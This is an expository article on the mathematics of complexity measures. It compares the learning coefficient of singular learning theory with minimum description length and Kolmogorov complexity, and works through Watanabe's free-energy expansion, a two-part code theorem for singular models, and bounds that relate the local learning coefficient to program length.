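# The learning coefficient of singular learning theory compared with description length and Kolmogorov complexity

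## What the learning coefficient, description length and Kolmogorov complexity each measure

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings make the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it from about 2001. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures a model's complexity. Two older theories also measure complexity. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures the number of bits a sender needs to transmit a set of data. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, measures the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

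The learning coefficient, description length and Kolmogorov complexity each make Occam's razor precise, but they may not be interchangeable. The distinction has some importance for AI alignment, where Solomonoff-style arguments and arguments within infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set) need a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is the obvious candidate, but nobody can compute it, whereas researchers can at least estimate the learning coefficient of a trained network. Whether the learning coefficient can stand in for Kolmogorov complexity is unsettled. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) introduces description length and the learning coefficient as two separate notions of simplicity. A commenter on the online essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning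 Theory* treated it as agreed that Kolmogorov complexity and the local form of the learning coefficient are "potentially measuring different things".

### Probability distributions as codes

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible message. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver reading from left to right always knows where each codeword ends. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sequence 1421 becomes 0111100, which can be decoded in only one way.

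Short codewords are scarce. Once the sender has used 0 as a codeword, every other codeword must start with 1, and half of all possible strings are gone. Kraft's inequality makes this exact: a prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if

Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) ≤ 1.

In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so there is no room for a fifth codeword.

The terms of the sum behave like probabilities, so statisticians treat codes and distributions as equivalent. Any prefix code defines a distribution that gives a codeword of length L probability 2^(−L), though these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Conversely, any distribution P yields a prefix code in which the codeword for message x has length −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole number, so an event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same correspondence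 to treat a complexity measure as a prior, in which simpler hypotheses have shorter codewords and therefore higher probabilities.

If the data really come from a distribution q, the code with the shortest average length is the one that corresponds to q itself. A sender who uses another distribution p wastes some bits. The average waste per symbol is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log (q(x)/p(x)),

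which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Suppose a sender encodes tosses of a fair coin with a code designed for a coin that lands heads three times in four. The waste comes to about 0.21 bits per toss, or some 2,100 bits over 10,000 tosses. The KL divergence will return below as the "error" of a model.

### The MDL principle and the two-part code

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts with three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first consists of 2,500 copies of 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise haphazard. A code based on each bit having a 0.2 probability of being 1 needs about 0.72 bits per symbol, or roughly 7,200 bits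 in total. Each sequence can be compressed exactly to the extent that it is regular, and MDL identifies learning with finding such compression.

The oldest version of the principle uses a two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H and then the data D with its help, and the best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H).

When H is a probability distribution, L(D|H) is −log P(D|H). Reducing one of the two terms often increases the other. For any n points in the plane with different horizontal positions, a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through all of them. This leaves no errors to encode, but the sender must transmit n coefficients. A straight line takes only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The same trade-off determines how precisely to state a parameter. The sender could give the proportion of 1s in the haphazard sequence to twenty decimal places,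 but most of those digits would add more bits than they save.

L(H) depends on the code. The same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another, so the choice of code could determine the answer. Rissanen later replaced the two-part code with a single code for a whole family of distributions, designed so that its length stays close to that of the best-fitting member for any data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reports that, for well-behaved families with k parameters, the extra length over the best-fitting member is (k/2) log n plus a constant, where n is the number of data points. For the coin-like sequence, with one parameter and n = 10,000, the (k/2) log n term is about 6.6 bits. Neural networks are not well-behaved in this sense.

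Redundancy, a related term, is how much longer a message is than it would be if the coder knew the true distribution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for two-part codes, where it includes both the bits that describe the hypothesis and the extra bits needed to encode the data because the hypothesis is slightly wrong.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

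Statisticians who use MDL restrict the description language so that they can compute description lengths. Kolmogorov complexity allows any program as a description. Its definition uses a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can simulate every other. The plain Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt. The prefix-free version, K(x), adds the requirement that no halting program may be the beginning of another, so the halting programs form a prefix code and their lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality.

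A string of n zeros has a K of at most about log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, since a program only needs to specify n and print that many zeros. The same bound, with a different constant, holds for the first n binary digits of π. Most strings have no such short program. At most a fraction 2^(m−n) of n-bit strings have a K of m or less, so fewer than one in a thousand have a K at least ten bits below n.

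The definition extends from strings to functions and probability distributions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. This form is the relevant one for a neural network because we are interested in the function it computes from inputs to outputs.

K depends on the choice of U, but by the invariance theorem, the values of K(x) for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the proof with LISP and Java. A Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP turns any Java program into a LISP program that is longer only by the fixed length of the compiler, and a compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bound. The theorem holds for both the prefix-free version of K, as in *Information vs Dimension* (2024), and the plain version, as in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026).

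The constant c does not depend on x, but it can be as large as the length of a compiler. This hardly matters for long strings, but Grünwald warns that for small data sets the invariance theorem is of little use, and the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary choices of syntax. A difference of a few bits in K between two short objects therefore has no machine-independent meaning. K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. A search can lower the upper bound on K by finding shorter programs, but there is no general way to tell when the shortest one has been found.

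The shortest programs form a prefix code, so the weights 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of hypothesis x, add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) explains that the sum could exceed 1 if the programs were not prefix-free. This prior is called the Solomonoff prior, though Solomonoff himself defined the weight of x as the probability that a universal machine outputs x when its program consists of random bits. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

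The prior has a property that accounts for most of its appeal. For every computable distribution f there is a constant, equal to K(f) up to a fixed amount, such that

2^(K(f) + constant) · 2^(−K(x)) ≥ f(x) for all x.

Taking logarithms shows that a coder who uses the Solomonoff prior needs at most about K(f) more bits than a coder who knows the truth f, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

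When data x come from a simple source f, the average of K(x) is also close to the ordinary code lengths of the previous sections. It exceeds the entropy of f (the shortest possible average code length, to within a bit) by at most K(f) plus a constant. For individual objects, entropy and K can differ. If a distribution puts all its probability on one long patternless string, its entropy is zero, since a receiver who knows the distribution learns nothing from the message, but the string's K is as large as its length. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the contrast, the information in an outcome in Shannon's theory depends on its probability under a chosen source, while Kolmogorov complexity is defined without a source.

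### The learning coefficient

The third measure, the learning coefficient, requires some definitions. A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions p_w, one for each parameter w in a bounded region W of d-dimensional space. For example, a neural network architecture is a parametrised model in which w lists all the weights. The data come from a distribution q, called the truth, which is realizable if p_w = q for some w in W. The error of w is the KL divergence D(q‖p_w), the average number of extra bits (or natural-log units) per data point needed to encode the data using p_w instead of q.

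*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in dividing models into regular and singular. In a regular model, different parameters always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as w moves in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Linear regression is the usual example of a regular model. Layered neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models are singular, according to the introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*. RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the name algebraic geometers use for λ.

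Two small models show the difference. Both consist of normal distributions with variance 1, and in both cases the true distribution has mean 0. In the regular model the mean is w, and the error is w²/2. In the singular model the mean is w², so w and −w give the same distribution, and the Fisher information, 4w², is zero at w = 0. The error is w⁴/2, which is much flatter near the optimum, so a small change in w there barely alters the predictions. This flatness is called degeneracy.

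The learning coefficient measures how much room there is for near-optimal parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose error is at most ε. If the error is w², this set is the interval from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the error is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficients are the exponents of ε, 1/2 and 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the volume of near-optimal parameters is ten times larger for the degenerate model, whose error is w⁴, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks.

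Watanabe proved that the volume always follows a law of this kind, provided the error is an analytic function of w, roughly one that a power series describes near every point. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a whole number called the multiplicity. The proof relies on Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which permits a change of coordinates that turns any such error function, however tangled its set of zeros, into a product of powers. After that step the volume is easy to compute.

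The multiplicity is 1 in both examples above. It is 2 for about the simplest two-layer network, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the true function is zero. The error is then proportional to w₁²w₂², and the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The table gives exact values for four error functions when each parameter runs from −1 to 1. "Share" is the proportion of parameter space with error at most ε (the ε-volume), and "bits" is −log₂ of that share.

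| Error | Share | λ | m | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| w₁² + w₂² | (π/4) ε | 1 | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| w₁² w₂² | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 4.2 | 9.9 |

In a regular model with d parameters, the error is approximately quadratic near the optimum, and λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often much less, so statisticians treat 2λ as an effective number of parameters. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) works out cases in which each ordinary parameter counts as one and each degenerate parameter counts as a fraction, which gets smaller as more derivatives vanish. For example, the single parameter in the model with mean w² counts as one half.

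λ depends on the true distribution as well as the architecture. In the singular model, with mean w², λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when the true mean changes from 0 to 1, because the optimal parameters are then 1 and −1 and the error near each is quadratic. λ also depends on how the model is parameterized. Lau and colleagues prove that the local form of λ does not change under a smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates. The map from w to w² is not smoothly invertible at zero, so two models can contain exactly the same distributions (normal, with means from 0 to 1) and still have different learning coefficients for the same truth.

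The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a single parameter w*, such as the one a trained network has reached. It is the same exponent computed only from parameters in a small ball around w*, with the error measured as the rise in expected loss above its value at w*. The point w* must be a local minimum of the expected loss but need not be a global one. If the error is (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. The global coefficient is 1/4, the smaller of the two, because for small ε nearly all the good parameters lie near w = 1.

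Exact learning coefficients are known from theory for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Urdshals and colleagues point out that they are not known for large transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by running a noisy form of gradient descent near the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises on average, with a smaller rise giving a lower estimate. The "estimated LLC" in an experiment is a number of this kind, so it includes any errors from the sampling.

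### Bits, objects and rates

The three measures describe different quantities. K is the number of bits assigned to an object, such as a string, a function or a distribution. Once the universal machine is fixed, K depends only on that object, with no reference to a data set, a model or a true distribution. A description length is the number of bits assigned to data under a particular code, and it changes with the code. λ is a rate rather than a number of bits, and it is defined for a parametrised model together with a true distribution.

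λ does yield a number of bits as soon as someone chooses a precision. To single out the parameters with error below ε, within the whole space, takes −log₂ of their share, which for m = 1 is close to λ log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. Lau and colleagues put it this way: λ is the number of additional bits needed to halve an error that is already small. In the table, the model with error w² needs half a bit more per halving, and the one with error w⁴ a quarter of a bit.

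The precision ε can be chosen from the sample size. With n data points, even the best-fitting parameter typically has an error of order 1/n, so there is no point in stating it more precisely. Urdshals and colleagues therefore set ε = a/n for a constant a, and the parameter's description length becomes λ log n to leading order. The same expression is the complexity penalty in the free energy, which is the code length that a Bayesian mixture over the whole model assigns to the data.

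λ leaves out the constant c, which can determine which of two errors takes more bits at a fixed precision. For example, the error 10⁸w⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than w², but at ε = 10⁻⁴ its good parameters take 10.0 bits to single out, against 6.6 for w². The two take the same number of bits only when ε falls to 10⁻⁸. Ranking by λ gives the order in the limit as ε approaches 0, but a real network has finite data and finite precision. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by estimating the local volume itself at a chosen tolerance, which also makes it possible to study networks far from any minimum of the loss.

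K is also fixed only up to an additive constant, which depends on the choice of computer and does not go away with more data. The constant that the learning coefficient leaves out depends instead on the shape of the error function, and it becomes negligible next to λ log n as the amount of data n grows.

A claim that the learning coefficient "is" a description length or a program length can therefore mean several things, some much stronger than others. It may mean that the number of bits in some explicit code equals λ log n, up to terms that grow more slowly. One quantity can then replace the other, but only for that code and that way of choosing the precision. Even equality with the best code for a given model would not establish equality with K, because K is a minimum over all programs, not just those that use the model's parameters.

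A weaker claim is that program length bounds λ from above. A truth with a short program would then have a low learning coefficient, but a low learning coefficient would not imply a short program, because the degeneracy could have another cause. Such a bound therefore wouldn't let anyone estimate λ for a network and conclude that the network computes something simple.

A similarity of role is a still weaker relation. A coder using the Solomonoff prior needs at most about K(f) more bits than one who knows the true f, and for a Bayesian mixture over a parametrised model the excess is about λ log n. Both quantities measure the extra code length that comes from not knowing the truth, in theorems of the same form. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) draws connections between the two theories while deriving an error bound for neural networks. The similarity of role can suggest where to look for a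 tighter relation, but it does not by itself constrain the values of K and λ, which could appear in the same place in two theorems and still rank a given pair of networks in opposite orders.

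## Proofs from statistics that the learning coefficient is a code length

For a fixed model, the learning coefficient λ is a code length in the sense that explicit codes exist whose redundancy is λ log n, up to terms that grow more slowly. The proofs generalise a result for regular models that Jorma Rissanen, Bertrand Clarke, Andrew Barron and others developed between 1978 and 1990.

### Redundancy in regular models

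In MDL, a universal code is a single code for a whole model whose length stays close to that of the best-fitting member. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the term in this sense. Rissanen's two-part code and the Bayesian mixture are both universal codes.

Rissanen's code lays a grid over the parameter space. With n data points, the best estimate of a parameter typically misses the true value by about 1/√n, so the sender can use a grid with that spacing. A unit interval then contains about √n grid points, and naming one of them takes ½ log n bits, or about 10 bits for a million data points. For d parameters the total is (d/2) log n. In a regular model, the error grows with the square of the distance from the best estimate, so rounding to the grid raises the error by about 1/n per data point and adds only a constant number of bits over all n points.

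The Bayesian mixture averages the probability of the data over all parameters, weighted by a prior density φ(w). For regular models, Grünwald and Roos give its code length as

−log p_ŵ(xⁿ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ) + o(1),

where xⁿ stands for the n data points, ŵ is the best-fitting parameter, I is the Fisher information matrix and o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as n grows. The formula requires that the best-fitting parameter stay away from the boundary of the parameter space. For a sequence of 10,000 bits of which a fifth are 1s, and a uniform prior, the three terms after the first come to 5.3, 1.3 and 0 bits, or 6.6 bits in total. Clarke and Barron proved the matching expansion for the redundancy, with the same leading term.

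Of these three terms, only (d/2) log(n/2π) grows with n. The prior appears in a constant term, so giving simple truths a higher prior density would shorten their codes by a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. Rissanen also proved that, in a regular model, no code has an average redundancy much below (d/2) log n, except on a set of true parameters with zero volume.

The mixture formula comes from Laplace's approximation, which treats the likelihood near its peak as a Gaussian bump. The volume under this bump is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by √det I, where I is the Fisher information matrix. If I is singular, its determinant is zero, and the formula gives an infinite volume and a code length of minus infinity. The formula fails because it replaces the error with a quadratic function. In the model with mean w² and a true mean of 0, for example, the error is w⁴/2. The bump exp(−nw⁴/2)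 has a width of about n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so encoding the parameter takes about ¼ log n, or 5 bits for a million data points instead of 10. Many singular models don't have a single peak to expand around, because the optimal parameters form a curve or a surface.

### Free energy as a code length

The free energy is the code length of the Bayesian mixture,

F_n = −log ∫ p_w(x₁) ⋯ p_w(x_n) φ(w) dw.

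Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that, for singular as well as regular models,

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here L_n(w₀) is the average loss (negative log-probability) of an optimal parameter w₀ on the n data points, m is the multiplicity, and O_p(1) is a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term is the code length for someone who already knew w₀, and the other terms together are the extra length needed without knowing it. According to *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020), the formula reduces to the usual Laplace approximation only when λ = d/2 and m = 1.

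The volume law explains where λ comes from. Subtracting n L_n(w₀) leaves the negative logarithm of an integral that weights a parameter with error t by about e^(−nt). Parameters with errors much larger than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is roughly the volume of the parameters with error below 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of the integral is therefore roughly λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

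This sketch treats the error measured on the data as if it were the expected error. The difference between the two is random and, after rescaling, takes the undefined form 0/0 at the optimal parameters. Watanabe resolved this by using coordinates u that Hironaka's theorem provides. In these coordinates, the expected error is u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior volume element contains a similar product with exponents h₁, …, h_d. The rescaled difference is then well defined and converges to a Gaussian process, so it affects only the bounded term. The coordinates also give λ directly as the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m as the largest number of coordinates that attain this value together.

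The free energy F_n is a code length at every n, without approximation. For each w, the probabilities of all possible data sequences of length n add up to 1, so their averages under the prior also add up to 1. These averages therefore form a single distribution, called the mixture. For discrete data, there is a prefix code that encodes any sequence in F_n bits, rounded up, when logarithms are taken to base 2. Watanabe's theorem describes how this code length grows with n.

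The sender can also transmit the data one point at a time, using the predictions of the current posterior (the prior updated on the data so far) to encode the next point. Encoding that point takes F_(n+1) − F_n nats (natural-log units). Watanabe shows that this is, on average, about λ/n more than the code length under the optimal parameter. For λ = 50, the excess is about 0.05 nats on the thousandth data point and 0.00005 on the millionth. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is close to ln n, the excesses add up to about λ ln n.

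The value of λ depends on the prior, which matters for the comparison with MDL. Rissanen favoured the code that minimises the worst-case excess over the best-fitting member of the model. In regular models, this code behaves for large n like a mixture with Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √det I(w). But this density is zero at singular parameters, and Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior makes λ at least d/2. In the model with mean w², Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|, so the prior probability of an error below ε shrinks like ε^(1/2) instead of the ε^(1/4) given by a uniform prior on w, and λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Jeffreys' prior spreads its weight evenly over the means, whereas the uniform prior on w concentrates weight on means near zero. The shorter code for a true mean of 0 therefore comes from how codewords are assigned, and the same assignment gives longer codes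 for other true means. This agrees with Rissanen's lower bound, which allows exceptions at isolated true distributions such as this one.

Different solutions within one model can have different code lengths. Lau and colleagues use a local version of the formula, in which the mixture covers only a neighbourhood of a local minimum w* and the local learning coefficient (LLC) replaces λ. Suppose one minimum has an LLC of 10, and another has an LLC of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per data point. The second takes 40 ln n more nats to specify but 0.001n fewer nats to encode the data, so it gives the shorter code only once n exceeds about 527,000. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions. In a regular model, every minimum has the same leading complexity, d/2, so the code lengths of two minima can differ only through their loss and the lower-order terms.

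The formula can't be applied directly to a real data set because λ depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe instead averages the total loss n L_n(w) over a posterior flattened by multiplying the log-likelihood by 1/log n. The average equals n L_n(w₀) + λ log n up to smaller terms. Lau and colleagues' LLC estimator is a local version of this method.

The expansion also requires the second moment of the log-ratio between p_(w₀) and p_w to be at most a constant multiple of the error of w. This holds if the truth is realizable or the model is regular at the truth. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy then grows differently. The formula is asymptotic and doesn't specify how much data is needed for λ log n to exceed the bounded term, so *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite samples.

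### A two-part code for singular models

The Bayesian mixture never names a parameter. Someone who compresses a trained network, however, sends one particular set of weights, and this resembles a two-part code. Urdshals and colleagues therefore construct a two-part code for singular models. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any true distribution q in the model and n independent data points from q, its redundancy is

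R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The code itself doesn't depend on q, although λ and m do.

The construction begins with a finite grid of distributions, called an ε-net, such that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε of some grid point. Unlike Rissanen's grid, which divides up the parameter space, this one divides up the distributions, so different weight settings that make the same predictions can share a grid point.

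The next step assigns a codeword to each grid point p*. Its length is

log (Vol(W) / V(p*)),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(p*) is the volume of parameters w for which the KL divergence D(p_w‖p*) is at most ε. A distribution that many parameters approximate gets a short codeword. The regions around different grid points can overlap, so these shares may add up to slightly more than Kraft's inequality allows. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment is approximate and appeal to a careful choice of centres. If no parameter belongs to more than N regions, dividing every share by N is enough, and this adds only log₂ N bits to each codeword.

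The sender finds the best-fitting distribution in the model, rounds it to a grid point p*, sends the codeword for p*, and encodes the data with p*. The redundancy is the length of the codeword plus the sum of log(q(xᵢ)/p*(xᵢ)) over the data. This sum has an expected part, n D(q‖p*), and a random part.

The tolerance ε remains to be chosen. A smaller ε brings the grid point closer to the best-fitting distribution, but it also shrinks the volumes and lengthens the codewords. If the multiplicity is 1 and rounding costs nε, the quantity to minimise is roughly

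λ log(1/ε) + nε,

and setting its derivative to zero gives ε = λ/n, in line with the choice of ε = a/n described earlier. A finer grid wastes bits. With ε = 1/n², the codeword would cost about 2λ log n and the data part would still not fall below a constant, because the best-fitting distribution is itself slightly off. A coarser grid is worse. Raising ε from 1/n to 100/n when λ = 1/2 saves 3.3 bits on the codeword, but the rounding can add over 140 bits to the data.

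With ε = a/n, the expected part of the extra code length for the data stays bounded. The random part does too, because the variance of the log-ratio shrinks in proportion to the divergence, so Bernstein's inequality (a bound on how far a sum of independent terms differs from its mean) limits the fluctuations. Only the length of the codeword grows with n.

The codeword depends on the volume around p*, which is random, while λ describes the volume around the truth q. Urdshals and colleagues show that each kind of region contains the other once its tolerance is enlarged by a constant factor. Changing ε by a factor C shifts λ log(1/ε) by λ log C, which doesn't grow with n. They can therefore apply the volume law at q with ε = a/n, which gives a codeword length of λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. This matches the redundancy of the Bayesian mixture to the same order.

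### Three error functions on the unit square

The table compares code lengths for three error functions in a model with two parameters between 0 and 1. For a million data points and a = 1, the tolerance is ε = 10⁻⁶. "Bits" is −log₂ of the share of the unit square of parameters with error at most ε, and "next halving" is the number of extra bits if ε is halved. "Mixture" is the corresponding penalty in the Bayesian code, −log₂ of the integral of exp(−10⁶ × error), leaving out the random noise in the data.

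| Error | λ | m | Share | Bits | Next halving | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00000079 | 20.3 | 1.00 | 20.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0010 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.1 |
| w₁² w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0079 | 7.0 | 0.44 | 7.2 |

The first error function is regular, and its good parameters form a quarter disc of area (π/4)ε in the corner of the square. In the second, w₂ has no effect on the error, so the good parameters form a strip of width 0.001 and the sender needs to specify only w₁. Specifying a point on a uniform grid with spacing 0.001 in both directions would take 19.9 bits in all three cases.

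The third error function has the same λ as the second but takes 3 fewer bits because of its multiplicity. Its good parameters satisfy w₁w₂ ≤ 0.001. The strips along the two axes have a combined area of about 0.002, but most of the area, about 0.0059, lies between the strips and the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 0.001. The exact total area is √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The factor √ε accounts for 10.0 bits, and the factor in brackets, which is about 7.9, reduces this by 3.0 bits.

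This reduction grows slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻¹², the √ε factor contributes 19.9 bits and the bracket subtracts 3.9, so λ log₂(1/ε) becomes a better approximation in relative terms even as the absolute gap widens. At a realistic precision, though, the multiplicity can distort estimates of λ. Estimating λ from the extra bits needed to halve ε at ε = 10⁻⁶ would give 0.44, about an eighth below the true value of 1/2.

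### The assumptions of the two-part code theorem

Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent data a severe weakness for applications to language, because the next word in a text depends on the words before it. They suggest treating each chunk of text the length of the model's context window as one data point, so that n is the number of chunks instead of words. This reasonably describes how some training pipelines feed text to a model. This approach leaves out what a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and it doesn't cover the probability of a long answer to a given prompt.

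The true distribution must also be realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Human writing almost certainly does not meet this condition. If the best parameter w₀ still has a positive error, the redundancy contains a term n D(q‖p_(w₀)), which eventually becomes much larger than λ log n. One can measure the excess code length relative to w₀ instead of the truth, but then Watanabe's condition on the log-ratio may fail.

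Urdshals and colleagues assume a finite alphabet, meaning that each data point can take only finitely many values. This excludes continuous measurements, including the normal distributions in the examples above. They make the assumption to simplify the exposition and see no fundamental obstacle to removing it.

A more consequential requirement is that every distribution in the model give every outcome a probability of at least some fixed δ > 0. This excludes models that can give an outcome zero probability, such as a coin model whose parameter can be 0. A language model with bounded weights satisfies the requirement, since it gives every token some probability. However, the proof has to enlarge the tolerance by a factor of order 1/δ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and chunks of 2,048 tokens, there are about 2^32,000 possible chunks, so δ is at most 2^(−32,000). The proof then allows a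 discrepancy of about 32,000λ bits in its "bounded" term, while λ log₂ n is only 30λ bits for a billion chunks. The actual discrepancy may be far smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that λ log n is the main part of the code length for a real language model.

The proof relies on singular learning theory, so it also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights. Strictly speaking, this excludes networks with the common ReLU unit, whose output has a corner at zero.

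The sender and the receiver must already share the model, including its architecture, its parameter space and the rule for constructing the net. The λ log n bits encode only the choice of a distribution within the model, so they are not the length of a complete description of a network. Comparing two architectures by λ alone leaves out the bits needed to describe each one. The code lengths also depend on the parameterization, as λ does.

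The theorem proves that an idealised code exists, but no one can compute the volumes it requires for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument to connect the theorem to practical methods such as quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and then test the connection experimentally.

### A single program for every sample size

Theorem 1 uses a different grid for each n and doesn't count the description of the model. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* removes both limitations by turning the Bayesian mixture into one fixed program. The paper uses the Solomonoff distribution M, with a version of Solomonoff's own definition of his prior: M(z) is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces an output beginning with z.

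The program generates data instead of encoding it. It starts with the whole parameter space as its current cell. Before it produces the t-th data point, it divides the cell into smaller cubes and picks one at random according to the prior, repeating this until the log-probability of any outcome varies by at most 1/t² within the cell. It then draws the data point from the distribution at the centre of the cell. The approximation errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, whereas with a fixed grid they would grow in proportion to n. For every sequence and every n, the program's probability of producing the sequence therefore differs from the Bayesian mixture's probability by a factor of at most e^(π²/6), or about 2.4 bits.

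Random input bits spell out this program and its model description with a fixed positive probability. It follows that −log M(xⁿ) is at most F_n plus a constant, and under Watanabe's conditions

−log M(xⁿ) ≤ n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The constant now includes the length of the model's description, which Theorem 1 omits. The result requires a computable model, data points that are bit strings of fixed length, and probabilities bounded below.

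The inequality only bounds the Solomonoff code length from above, because M also includes the contributions of all other programs. Some of these may describe the data in far fewer bits, as happens when the truth has a short program that the model's parameters don't reflect. Every computable model also gives its own bound, with its own λ. The learning coefficient of one architecture therefore limits how fast the Solomonoff code's excess over w₀ can grow, but doesn't determine the actual rate.

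### The cost of refining a parameter

Daniel Murfet, who co-authored the three papers on the LLC, the two-part code and the Solomonoff distribution, has also used volumes to relate the LLC to the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's parameters. His argument concerns the conditional complexity K(w′|w), the length of the shortest program that outputs w′ given w as input.

Suppose a rough parameter near a local minimum w* has an error of at most ε, and the aim is a refined parameter with an error of at most η. The sender can get there by halving the allowed error again and again. For small errors and a multiplicity of 1, each halving costs about λ bits, where λ is the LLC at w*. Going from ε to η takes log₂(ε/η) halvings, which suggests the bound

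K(refined parameter | rough parameter) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η), approximately.

With an LLC of 100, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes about ten halvings and costs roughly 1,000 bits.

When λ is less than 1, a single halving takes a fraction of a bit, which the sender can't transmit separately. The sender can instead encode all the halvings together. Sender and receiver generate the same pseudo-random list of points from the larger set, and the sender transmits the position of the first point that falls in the smaller set. This position is typically around (ε/η)^λ, the ratio of the two volumes, so sending it takes about λ log₂(ε/η) bits, plus a small overhead to mark where the number ends. To generate the list, the receiver needs the error function, which depends on the truth. If the receiver doesn't already have this function, describing it takes additional bits.

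This is only an upper bound because successive refinement is one way of describing the parameter, while K is the length of the shortest description of any kind. For example, a model with one parameter, a quadratic error and an optimum at exactly 1/3 has an LLC of 1/2. Refining the parameter from an error of 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰⁰ takes about 329 bits by this method, but a short program can print as many digits of 1/3 as required and needs only the stopping point as input. A high LLC therefore doesn't show that a parameter is complex in Kolmogorov's sense.

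The bound also leaves out the bits needed to specify the first rough parameter, which can be most of the total. In the earlier example, 10⁸w⁴, reaching an error of 10⁻⁴ takes 10.0 bits. Reaching an error of 1 takes 6.6 of those bits, and refining the parameter from there takes only 3.3. In a trained network, the rough parameter may already encode most of what the network has learned. A low LLC means that refining such a parameter takes few bits, but it does not limit the length of the program needed to produce the rough parameter.

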